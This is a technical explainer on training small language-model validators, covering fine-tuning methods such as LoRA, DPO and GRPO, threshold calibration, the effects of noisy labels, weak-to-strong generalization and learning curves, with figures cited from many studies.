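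When the training format matches the test, the difference is much smaller. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) trained Qwen3 models both ways on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The classification layer led 80.95% to 78.50% at 0.6 billion parameters and 90.81% to 89.33% at 1.7 billion. At 4 billion, its lead of about a third of a point was not statistically significant. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, also found no significant difference between their best models of each kind when sorting patents.

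The study did find that generated labels were more fragile. The same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had an F1 of 0.75 when the labels were single letters and 0.85 when they were in a structured list. With a classification layer, half of the runs with the study's best model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, failed to learn the task. A developer should therefore train with several random seeds and use the development set to choose among the resulting models.

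For a validator that only has to accept or reject, a classification layer seems the best starting point. An encoder is the fastest option. In Yousefiramandi and Cooney's tests, an encoder with 149 million parameters processed about 90 patents a second, compared with about two for the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

### Choosing and adapting the base model

Larger base models usually make better validators, but the gains can be small. In Xie and colleagues' table, going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters raises the classification layer's score only from 0.84 to 0.86. The instruction-following version of a model isn't always a better starting point than the raw version. Xu and colleagues found the instruction-following version of Qwen3-8B "over-trained" and started from the raw version instead. With a classification layer, Yousefiramandi and Cooney's 1-billion-parameter Llama reached an F1 of 0.82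 in its raw version and only 0.60 in its instruction-following version. Trying two or three candidates on the development set takes little compute.

Changing every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory, because the training software has to store several extra numbers for each one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a method that avoids most of this. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

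W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The developer chooses a small rank r, and α sets the size of the change. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. After training, the developer can add the scaled product BA to W₀ and discard A and B, so the model runs at its original speed.

The two small matrices have r(d + k) trained parameters in total. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 for matrices about 4,096 wide. For a square matrix of that size, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. A variant called QLoRA also stores the fixed weights at lower precision. Yousefiramandi and Cooney used it to train models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory.

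Training so few parameters doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It worked best when applied to all of a model's layers, including the large ones where Hu and colleagues had not used it. It also needed a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

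The company also gives a rough argument for why low ranks can be enough in reinforcement learning, where each attempt at a problem yields about one bit of information, whether the answer was right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits, while even a rank of 1 gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama about 3 million trained parameters. By the same reasoning, 10,000 valid-or-invalid labels contain at most 10,000 bits, so a validator is much more likely to memorise its labels, including the wrong ones, than to have too few parameters to learn them. The usual precaution is to stop training when results on the development set stop improving.

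### Three ways to learn from a labelled verdict

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the label. For a classification layer or a one-word answer, this means minimising the cross-entropy loss. Supervised fine-tuning is probably enough for a simple validator, because raising the probability of the right verdict lowers that of the wrong one.

Training a model to write critiques is harder because, as Xu and colleagues note, most datasets contain verdicts without reasons. A stronger model can write the critiques, but they may be unlike anything the small model would write. Xu and colleagues instead had the small model judge each item four times. They kept one critique that reached the labelled verdict, or dropped the item if none did. They then trained the model on the critiques they had kept and repeated the process with new items. They also removed the critique from a fixed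 share of the examples so that the model could give a verdict without one when speed mattered.

This method uses only the successful judgements, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) also learns from the failures. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train models on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other, without reinforcement learning. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) shows how to create such pairs from a labelled verdict by sampling several judgements of the same item and pairing those that agree with the label with those that don't. DPO then widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected judgements, relative to the model before training.

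Because DPO considers only that gap, it can succeed while making good judgements less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen judgement by 2 and that of the rejected one by 12. The gap has grown by 10, so the loss falls, although the model is now less likely to write the judgement it was supposed to learn. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) observed this problem on school mathematics problems and added a second term to the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the combined loss, which can be written as

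loss = −log σ(β[log(P(c)/P₀(c)) − log(P(r)/P₀(r))]) − λ·log P(c)/|c|

c is the chosen judgement, including its critique, and r is the rejected one. P is the probability under the model being trained, P₀ is the probability under the original model, and |c| is the length of the chosen judgement. The first part is DPO, where β controls how strongly the preference pulls the model away from the original. The second part is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen judgement, weighted by λ.

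In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own judgements and gets a reward when the final verdict matches the label, so it doesn't need prepared judgements. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of judgements for each item, 16 for the code judges in *JURIST* (2026), and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the verdicts are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that item. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that every token in a judgement gets the same credit, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason is rewarded as much as a sound one.

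The evidence doesn't clearly show which training method is best. Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge scored 55.7% on JudgeBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. J1-8B, a judge of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, scored 42.0%. But Xu and colleagues used 2.5 million training examples, so the data may explain more of the difference than the method.

### Selene Mini's mixed objective

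*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an open, general-purpose judge trained with the combined loss. A developer could use the same recipe to train a validator for a single task. Atla started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and assembled 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, covering yes-or-no classification, scoring, and choosing between two responses.

Each example already had a correct verdict, which became the chosen one. The team created the rejected verdict by reversing the correct one or, on a numerical scale, picking a score some distance away. They then prompted a model to write a critique arguing for each verdict. The critique failed to support its verdict in 23.7% of the rejected cases and 0.8% of the chosen ones. The team used a prompted consistency check to remove the faulty chosen examples. In the final mix, 70% of the pairs had critiques and 30% had only verdicts.

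The two parts of the loss had equal weight (λ = 1), and training made a single pass through the data, which took 16 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The average score across the three types of task rose from 0.660 for the original Llama to 0.756. Most of the improvement came from scoring responses and choosing between them. On the two yes-or-no benchmarks, which are closest to a validator's job, accuracy rose only from 89.4% to 91.5% and from 75.6% to 77.8%. Training on one well-defined task might improve accuracy more on such benchmarks, but Selene Mini's results don't show whether it would.

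### Setting the threshold and checking calibration

Once the model is trained, the developer chooses a threshold on the development set. A developer who needs 95% purity can try a range of thresholds and take the lowest one that reaches it. The developer then measures purity on the test set and reports that figure. The development figure would overstate the validator's purity, because the threshold was chosen to do well on that set. The estimate also needs enough accepted items to be precise. If 95 of 100 accepted items are valid, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points.

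Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that their encoder's accuracy barely changed over a wide range of thresholds, and they suggest using it without tuning the threshold. That is reasonable if only accuracy matters, but purity and recall can shift while accuracy stays the same, so a developer with a purity target should check purity directly.

The last step is to check calibration, because neural networks are often overconfident. A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the number inside σ by a constant. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used 1.75, which turns a probability of 95% into about 85% and gave almost perfect calibration. Scaling makes the probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't help the validator separate good items from bad, because the order of the items stays the same.

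Temperature scaling doesn't fully correct for a training set with an unusual share of invalid items. If invalid items are otherwise the same in both places, the correction is

corrected odds = validator's odds × [v/(1 − v)] / [t/(1 − t)]

where v is the share of valid items in the real pool and t the share in the training set. If half the training items were valid but 90% of the real pool is, the odds should be multiplied by nine. An item that the validator rates at 50% is then 90% likely to be valid.

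### Imbue's question-quality model

Work by the AI company Imbue shows how much can depend on the labels. Imbue wanted to remove confusing, ambiguous and unanswerable questions from public tests of language models. Its *Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding* describes how it selected 1,000 questions that it already suspected of being poor and had ten people answer each one, rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and indicate how far each of 13 possible faults applied, such as "The question can be interpreted in multiple ways".

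That makes 15 judgements per person and 150,000 in total for these questions. Imbue reports a total of 450,000. The extra 300,000 matches two further sets of 1,000 questions that Imbue had people judge but did not analyse.

Imbue reduced the judgements on each question to three numbers: the annotators' average confidence, how much they agreed on the answer, and the average severity of the faults. It measured agreement by entropy, which is 0 if all ten annotators choose the same answer, 0.61 if they split seven to three, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. It then combined the three numbers using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures what they have in common. On the question with the lowest combined score in one dataset, annotators split evenly between two answers and their confidence averaged 1.7 out of 10.

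Imbue then fine-tuned Llama 3 70B to say "yes" if a question was in the better half and "no" if it was in the worse half. The model was open but, at 70 billion parameters, not small. It was right on 61% of held-out questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability it gave to "yes" had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the human score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

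The training target was part of the problem. Splitting the questions at the midpoint gives opposite labels to questions of almost equal quality. All of these questions were already suspect, so the two halves may not have differed much. A criterion such as "no option is correct" would probably have been easier to learn than a combination of 15 ratings.

Imbue used the model to remove only the questions with a probability below 0.15, which made up 4.2% of the public questions, rather than to divide questions in half. Even a weak validator can be useful for such a small cut, as a rough calculation shows. If predicted and actual quality follow bell curves with a rank correlation of 0.41, about 84% of the removed questions would belong to the worse half, and about a third to the worst tenth. Random removal would give 50% and 10%. However, the cut would remove only about one in seven of the questions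 in the worst tenth.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the scores were meaningful. On RACE, a reading test, all the language models that Imbue tried correctly answered nearly every question with high predicted quality, and they did worse as predicted quality fell. Difficult but valid questions could produce the same pattern, so a low score should prompt a person to check the question but doesn't prove that it is flawed. Because the ranking is so weak, a lecturer could sensibly review the lowest-scoring questions first but could not assume that the rest were sound.

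## What do wrong labels do to a validator, and can it become more accurate than its labeller?

Almost every set of training labels contains errors, whether the labels come from people or models. A validator trained on them can become more accurate than the labels, or it can copy their errors. Which happens depends more on the pattern of the errors than on their number.

### Random and systematic noise

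Suppose a lecturer labels 10,000 exam questions and gets 1,000 wrong, mostly by clicking the wrong button when tired. These errors are random noise, spread across all kinds of questions, so any large group of similar questions has about nine right labels for every wrong one. A validator that learns the most common label in each group will learn the right verdicts.

Now suppose the labeller is a language model that labels questions valid even when they refer to a missing diagram, and that 1,000 of the questions have this fault. The labels are still 90% accurate, but the errors all follow the same pattern, which is called systematic noise. The validator will learn that such questions are valid, and more labels from the same model will only reinforce this mistake.

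A vague criterion can produce either kind of labelling error. If annotators understand "clear enough for a student" differently and each gets a random share of the questions, their differences partly cancel out. If one person labels everything, or everyone misreads the criterion in the same way, the validator learns the misreading.

Model labellers mostly produce systematic noise, because a model given the same prompt tends to repeat its mistakes on similar items. Switching to another model may not help much. Ye, Zhang and colleagues compared three models that had labelled the relationship between two things mentioned in a sentence, and found that the models confused the classes in similar ways (*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, 2025).

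Human labellers also tend to make particular kinds of error. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) examined labels that mark names in news articles. Experts' most common error was to find a name but give it the wrong type (74% of their errors). Crowd workers' was to miss a name altogether (62%), and GPT-3.5's was to mark ordinary words as names (45%).

### What flipped labels do to the best decision

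Let q be the true probability that an item is valid, given what the validator can read in it. Let p_v be the share of valid items that the labeller marks invalid, and p_i the share of invalid items that the labeller marks valid. An item can get the label "valid" because it is valid and the labeller was right, or because it is invalid and the labeller was wrong. The probability of that label, q′, is therefore

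q′ = q(1 − p_v) + (1 − q)p_i = p_i + (1 − p_v − p_i)·q

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) starts from this equation. A validator trained on the labels with cross-entropy loss learns to predict q′ instead of q.

If both flip rates equal p, subtracting one half from each side gives

q′ − ½ = (1 − 2p)(q − ½)

When p is below one half, q′ is above one half exactly when q is, so the best verdict on every item is the same as with perfect labels, as *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) also derives. But noisy labels give weaker evidence for that verdict. If the labeller flips 20% of labels, a question with a 95% chance of being valid is labelled "valid" 77% of the time, and one with a 5% chance is labelled "valid" 23% of the time. This shrinks the gap between them from 90 percentage points to 54.

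The random variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels. Detecting a signal that is (1 − 2p) times as strong therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels.

| Labels flipped at random | Signal left | Labels needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
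| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

Formal results contain the same factor. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) derives it for the step of a classic 1988 method that puts an upper limit on the noise rate. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the number of labels needed must grow at least this fast, even for a learner that can use quantum data.

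Flip rates are often unequal. Suppose a strict labeller marks 30% of valid questions invalid, but only 5% of invalid questions valid. Then q′ = 0.05 + 0.65q, which reaches 0.50 only when q is about 0.69. A validator that learns q′ and uses the usual cut-off of 0.50 will reject every question whose true chance of being valid is between 50% and 69%, even though most of those questions are valid. It will still classify clear cases correctly, since a question that is certainly valid has a q′ of 0.70.

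This error is easy to correct because q′ still rises with q, which keeps the validator's ranking correct. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on identifying cosmic gamma rays, points out that the only difficulty is finding the right cut-off. In this example it is 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.375. A developer who doesn't know the flip rates can choose the cut-off on a small set of carefully labelled items.

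Cannings and colleagues also let the flip rates vary from item to item. If valid and invalid items of the same kind are equally likely to get a wrong label, the best decisions are the same as with correct labels, as long as the flip rate is below one half for every kind of item. Systematic noise therefore does lasting harm where the labeller is wrong more often than right. For example, a validator learns to detect missing diagrams more slowly if the labeller misjudges 40% of the questions that have this fault, but at 60% it learns the wrong verdict, and more labels from the same labeller don't correct it.

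These results concern the best decision the labels allow, and some methods never reach it. In a simulation, Cannings and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in a dataset split 90/10 between two classes. As the dataset grew, two flexible methods came close to the lowest possible error rate, 7%, but a simpler one, linear discriminant analysis, stayed clearly above it.

### Random flips in practice

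In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on images of handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with about 10 if all the labels had been random. The network still recognised more than 90% of new digits.

It needed a lot of data to do so. With ten random labels for every correct one, reaching 90% took about 2,000 correct labels, or 22,000 in total. With fifty random labels for every correct one, it took 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in total. The second total is 23 times the first, close to the factor of about 21 that the squared-signal rule predicts.

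A validator can't tolerate as many labelling errors as a model that classifies ten digits. With ten digits, random errors are spread over nine wrong answers, so the right answer can remain the most common even when most labels are wrong. A validator chooses between only two answers, so all the errors for a given input fall on the same wrong answer.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three language models to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, with some of the training labels flipped at random. It then measured the models' accuracy against correct labels.

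| Labels flipped | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2 (0.5B) | Llama-2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

Every model was more accurate than its training labels, except Qwen2 when 40% of the labels were flipped. Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered accuracy by less than four points. Accuracy fell steeply at 40%, which fits the theory that going from 30% to 40% quadruples the number of labels needed. Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

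Adding typing or grammatical mistakes to the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. LoRA did not protect against wrong labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning, although the paper cites earlier work in which methods like LoRA were more robust.

### Real errors are harder to ignore

In these experiments, a computer chose which labels to corrupt. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared this noise with real errors, using six sets of labels for the same 5,885 news sentences. For each set, they made an artificial counterpart with a similar number of errors between the same classes, but in random places. They fine-tuned the same encoder on every set and tested it on corrected labels. When trained on correct labels, it had an F1 of 94.0.

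| Source of the labels | Real errors | F1 | Simulated errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 5.9% | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, using the right label if anyone gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 17.9% | 88.9 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 41.3% | 72.4 |
| Matching against databases of names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 39.2% | 74.5 |
| Rules and older models, majority vote | 40.4% | 65.9 | 41.2% | 63.1 |
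| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 47.2% | 68.6 |

Real errors did more damage than random ones in five of the six cases. The difference was clearest for the experts' errors, which lowered the score by 4.2 points, while a slightly larger number of random errors lowered it by only 0.3. When Merdjanovska and colleagues extended the training, the model began to fit the real errors immediately but fitted the random ones much later. A developer who estimates the damage from label errors by flipping labels at random will probably underestimate it.

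Ye and colleagues' controlled tests show how much the pattern of errors can matter. They corrupted half of the labels in a nine-class relationship classification task and trained BERT, a small encoder, on the result. When they spread the errors evenly over the other classes, BERT reached 65.1% accuracy, about 15 points above that of its labels. When they moved each class's errors to one similar class, it reached only 41.0%, because the right label and the favoured wrong one were then about equally common and BERT had no majority to learn.

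### When a student beats its labeller

A model trained on another model's labels is usually called a student, and the labeller its teacher. In *LLMaAA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain simply how the student can do better. Suppose the teacher labels each item correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the other items. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student also gives the right answer a probability of 0.7. Because the student chooses whichever answer has a probability above one half, it would then always be right.

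The assumption that the labeller makes errors "independently" is doubtful. A language model set to give its most likely answer will always label the same text in the same way, so its errors depend on the text. Zhang and colleagues reply that the errors are still effectively random across the whole range of texts. That seems right only for errors whose pattern the validator cannot detect. A small validator may miss a subtle pattern in its labeller's errors and so avoid copying it, but it will probably learn an obvious one, such as accepting any long and confident answer.

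The team fine-tuned BERT on 500 labels from ChatGPT for each of three tasks, which involved finding names or relationships in text. When the team chose the items on which the student was least certain, the students' average F1 was 79.2, compared with 75.3 for ChatGPT. With randomly chosen items, the students only matched ChatGPT. The team also used 100 human-labelled examples for each task, and BERT trained on those alone scored 75.1. Both results make the students' gain over ChatGPT less impressive.

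The student scored 56.6 at finding Chinese names when GPT-3 was its teacher, while GPT-3 itself scored 29.5. Training on the 100 human labels alone gave 73.0, so beating such a poor teacher proved little. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the student led by about one point (74.9 to 73.7). Two of the paper's five authors worked at Langboat, a Chinese AI company, and the paper presents such students as a cheaper substitute for large models.

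In a broader test, Ye and colleagues trained BERT on labels from five large models, covering 15 combinations of labeller, prompt and task. With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT beat its labeller in ten of them. Nine of those wins were on the relationship task, where the labellers were right only 41% to 58% of the time. For example, GPT-4o scored 56.5% without examples in its prompt, and the BERT model trained on its labels scored 58.6%.

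On the other three tasks, Llama-3-70B was the labeller and scored between 74% and 96%. BERT beat it in one case out of five. The task most like a validator's was deciding whether a financial sentence makes a numerical claim. BERT scored 90.5% on it with one prompt, against the labeller's 89.9%, and 95.1% with another, against 95.5%. A developer whose labeller is already good can probably expect to match it at lower cost, but not to beat it.

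*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) describes BERT models trained on 1,250 GPT-4 labels per task. Removing the labels that changed when GPT-4 was asked repeatedly left just over 1,000 and lowered average F1 by 0.004. The paper concludes that the models are fairly robust to noise. However, an error that GPT-4 repeats every time would stay in the training data, so this test doesn't show how much systematic errors matter.

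### Weak teachers and strong students

A student can also bring knowledge of its own. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what they called weak-to-strong generalization, as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new items, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

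performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 70, the student 80 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half of the gap. Burns and colleagues often found that students recovered part of the gap on language tasks and chess puzzles, but not when they were trained as reward models, which are similar to validators. Some students got worse towards the end of training as they learned their teachers' errors.

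The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models. It used LoRA to fine-tune a student, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on labels from a teacher, Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion. The student beat its teacher on 21 of the 25 datasets, and on the other four every model was almost perfect. EleutherAI scored the models on how well they ranked the items, which doesn't depend on the cut-off for accepting one, so a student with a good score could still accept too many or too few.

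Burns and colleagues argue that the large model already had a good idea of the task from its original training, and that drawing on that knowledge was easier than learning the small model's mistakes. This helps explain how a student can reject even some systematic errors. It is less encouraging for a small validator trained on a large model's labels, because the teacher usually knows more than the student. The validator can still average out random errors, but it has less knowledge to help it reject systematic ones.

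A student's advantage over its teacher can also be measured only on test items with more accurate labels than the teacher's, because if the teacher labelled the test, every correction by the student would count as a mistake.

### Stopping early

Neural networks often learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so stopping training when development results no longer improve can keep a model from memorising wrong labels. The development labels can contain errors too, but *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that if the right label remains the most likely one for every item, the classifier that is best on noisy labels is also best on correct ones.

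Early stopping works poorly when the model learns the errors alongside everything else. When Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the ideal case, using the correct test labels to pick the best stopping point, average F1 rose only from 77.2 to 77.8. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) observed in *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance* that BERT was about as confident in wrong labels as in right ones from early in fine-tuning.

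### Finding suspect labels with confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, introduced a way to find likely errors without any correct labels. For a validator, it would work as follows:

1. Divide the training items into four parts. Train a model on three and have it predict the fourth, then rotate, so that every item gets a probability from a model that never saw its label.
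2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the items that carry its label. This gives a threshold for the class.
3. Flag any item whose probability of belonging to the other class reaches that class's threshold.
4. Use the number of flagged items to estimate the flip rates, remove the flagged items, and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.85 for "valid" and 0.70 for "invalid". A question labelled valid is then suspect if the model gives it a 75% chance of being invalid, but a 75% chance of being valid isn't enough to make a question labelled invalid suspect. With separate thresholds, a model's general overconfidence about one class doesn't make all the labels of the other class suspect.

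Removing examples with suspect labels worked well at moderate levels of artificial noise. Northcutt and colleagues corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Removing the suspect examples raised accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1% with 20% of the labels wrong, and from 60.2% to 86.7% with 40% wrong. With 70% wrong, accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%. At the 20% level, about a third of the flagged labels were correct, so the method discarded some good data.

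The benefit disappeared on real errors in Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, where confident learning stayed within one point of ordinary training on every set of labels and was slightly worse on average. Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class. If a labeller always misses the same fault, the models in step 1 learn to miss it too, so their predictions agree with the wrong labels.

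A better method of finding the label errors would be very useful. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used the correct labels to keep only error-free sentences, average F1 rose from 77.2 to 86.0, even though much less data was left.

### Correcting the loss

Another approach keeps all the items and accounts for the flip rates during training. The model still produces q, its estimated probability that the item is valid. The training software converts q to q′ with the equation above and uses q′ to calculate the cross-entropy loss, so the model fits the noisy labels best when q is right.

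Suppose the labeller marks 30% of valid questions as invalid and 5% of invalid questions as valid. If the model gives a question a 98% chance of being valid but the label is "invalid", the ordinary loss is −log 0.02, or 3.9. The corrected q′ is 0.687, so the loss falls to −log 0.313, or 1.2. The apparent mistake then has much less influence on training, because this labeller often rejects valid questions.

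The correction depends on how accurately the error rates are estimated, and a single pair of rates cannot describe errors that depend on the item. Northcutt and colleagues report that one early version gained less than two points on CIFAR-10 when 20% of the labels were wrong, and lost about as much when 40% were wrong.

Ye and colleagues developed SiDyP, a more flexible method that estimates the correction separately for each item. It first fine-tunes BERT on the noisy labels and sets aside items that stay unusually far from others with the same label in the model's internal representation. It then takes one or more candidate labels for each item from the labels of its trusted neighbours. A second model is trained to recover the likely true label from the text and the noisy label, and the method gives more weight to candidates that match this model's predictions.

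This raised accuracy by about seven points on average over ordinary fine-tuning. With SiDyP, BERT beat its labeller in 14 of the 15 combinations, compared with ten before. On the two-class task of detecting numerical claims, accuracy rose less, from 90.5% to 93.6% and from 95.1% to 96.0%. The method relies on similar texts usually having the same true label. That may be less true of exam questions, where changing one number can make the answer key wrong.

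### Relabelling disputed items

A second labeller can help separate good labels from bad. Wang and colleagues had a large general model label every training item and give a confidence score for each class. Where its label matched the existing one, they kept the item. Where the labels differed and neither the large model nor BERT was confident, they mostly trusted the existing label, assuming the item was hard but correctly labelled. For the remaining items, they trained on the large model's probabilities.

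One test used 20 news topics, with 40% of the labels changed to similar topics. The method raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 82.0%, above the large model's own accuracy of about 75%. On three datasets with real errors, the gains were smaller, at three to five points.

Training succeeded on artificial errors mainly because 99% of the matching labels were correct. When two labellers choose among 20 topics and make independent mistakes, they rarely pick the same wrong one. A validator's labellers have only one possible wrong answer, so they agree on it more often. If one is 80% accurate and the other 75%, and their errors are independent, about 92% of their matching labels will be correct. If both are language models with similar habits, the figure could be much lower.

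Using the student as the second labeller is cheaper but less reliable. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023) reports that students learn the teacher's more accurate labels first. Its method trains another model on those labels and uses it to relabel the rest, which improved results on two datasets with few labels. But when EleutherAI relabelled the training data with the student's own predictions and trained a fresh copy, results did not improve consistently. Removing the labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier's predictions made results worse.

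*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) suggests why results might differ. It analyses a simplified case in which a second copy of a model learns from the first copy's predictions. The second copy corrects every error if the noise rate is within a certain range. Below that range, the first copy is already perfect, and above it, both copies keep all the errors.

### Adding a few correct labels

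All of these methods try to infer the truth from noisy labels, which is hardest when the errors are systematic. A small set of careful labels provides information that the noisy ones lack. Zhang and colleagues used their 100 human-labelled examples to reweight every training example, giving more weight to those that reduced the student's error on the human labels. The reweighting helped on all three tasks, and helped most where ChatGPT's labels were poor.

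Merdjanovska and colleagues used correct labels more directly, training on the noisy set first and then continuing on a small amount of correct data. F1 rose from 70.5 to 81.7 for the crowd workers' majority labels and from 62.6 to 72.1 for GPT-3.5's. Average F1 over all the sets was 82.7, compared with 78.4 for the best of the six methods they tested that used no correct labels.

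## Is it better to label more items or to label them more carefully?

Labelling many items once usually produces a better validator than labelling fewer items several times, provided that labelling errors are random and new items are cheap. Careful labels are worth more when errors follow a pattern or items are expensive to obtain. A pilot of under a thousand items is usually enough to tell which case applies.

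### A learning curve measured in detail

A learning curve shows how accuracy changes with the number of training labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) measures one for Laya, an encoder with 395 million parameters. Laya takes a message and a question, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each of the question's named options a probability.

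Khan and Misri had a larger language model write messages to fit chosen answers. The same model then answered each question without being given the intended answer, and they kept a row (a message, its question and the answer) only if the two answers matched. They trained Laya on up to 2,818 of these rows and tested it on 1,065 others. For comparison, they trained a word-count baseline, a simple statistical model that uses only the frequency of words and short strings of letters.

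| Training rows | Laya | Word-count baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | – |
| 143 | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| 281 | 74.6% | 61.8% |
| 564 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 987 | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,108 | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 85.9% |

Laya gained 17.5 points in total, 15.4 of them from the first half of the rows. The last 710 rows added nothing measurable. Khan and Misri fitted a curve to these results, but it proved unreliable for forecasting beyond the measured range. It levels off at 99.9%, even though a second model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels.

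With the full training set, the baseline scored so close to Laya that the difference could be chance, and it was ahead on messages in several languages (78.3% to 74.5%). With few labelled examples it was far behind, and it needed about 728 to match Laya's result with 143. Laya's earlier training therefore mainly reduced the number of labels it needed. Messages that a model writes for the same answer tend to resemble each other, which probably helps the baseline because it counts words. The baseline would be less useful for deciding whether an exam question has exactly one right answer, but it costs almost nothing to try.

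The smaller training runs also had fewer weight updates, 12 with 143 rows compared with 160 with the full set. When Khan and Misri repeated the 143 rows to give Laya about 160 updates, accuracy rose only to 76.2%, and the calibration error increased from 6.7% to 20.6%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from having fewer rows.

The number of rows needed also varied between tasks. Laya came within two points of its final accuracy after 22 rows on a sentiment task and after 859 rows on a task that involved sorting messages into 12 topics.

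### What a noisy label is worth

Khan and Misri then replaced some labels in the full training set with wrong answers. In one version, the wrong answer could be any other option. In the other, it was always the option that well-trained copies of Laya were most likely to confuse with the right one.

| Labels replaced | Laya | Change in points | Word-count baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – | 85.9% |
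| 10%, any option | 86.7% | −0.2 | 82.8% |
| 20%, any option | 83.5% | −3.4 | 79.1% |
| 40%, any option | 78.1% | −8.7 | 66.4% |
| 20%, confusable option | 79.4% | −7.4 | 75.8% |

With 20% random errors, the 2,818 rows gave the same accuracy as about 1,098 clean rows (39% as many), so one correct label was worth about 2.6 labels from that set. With 20% confusable errors, the rows were equivalent to about 455 clean ones (16%), and one correct label was worth about 6.2.

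Under the squared-signal rule from the previous section, rows with 20% random label errors are equivalent to 36% as many clean rows, which is close to the measured 39%. The match may be partly luck, because the rule assumes two options and many of these questions had more. At 40% errors, the rule gives 4%, but Laya reached the accuracy expected from about 16% as many clean rows.

One set of runs compared adding labels with correcting them. With half the rows (1,413) and 20% random errors, Laya scored 79.7%. Adding the other half, with the same error rate, raised this to 83.5%. Correcting every error in the first half instead raised it to 85.4%, though another run on those clean rows scored 84.3%. If a noisy row is worth 39% of a clean one, matching the corrected half would take about 2,200 more noisy rows. Checking all 1,413 rows would therefore be cheaper than labeling more if a careful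 label cost less than about 1.6 times as much as a quick one, assuming new messages were free.

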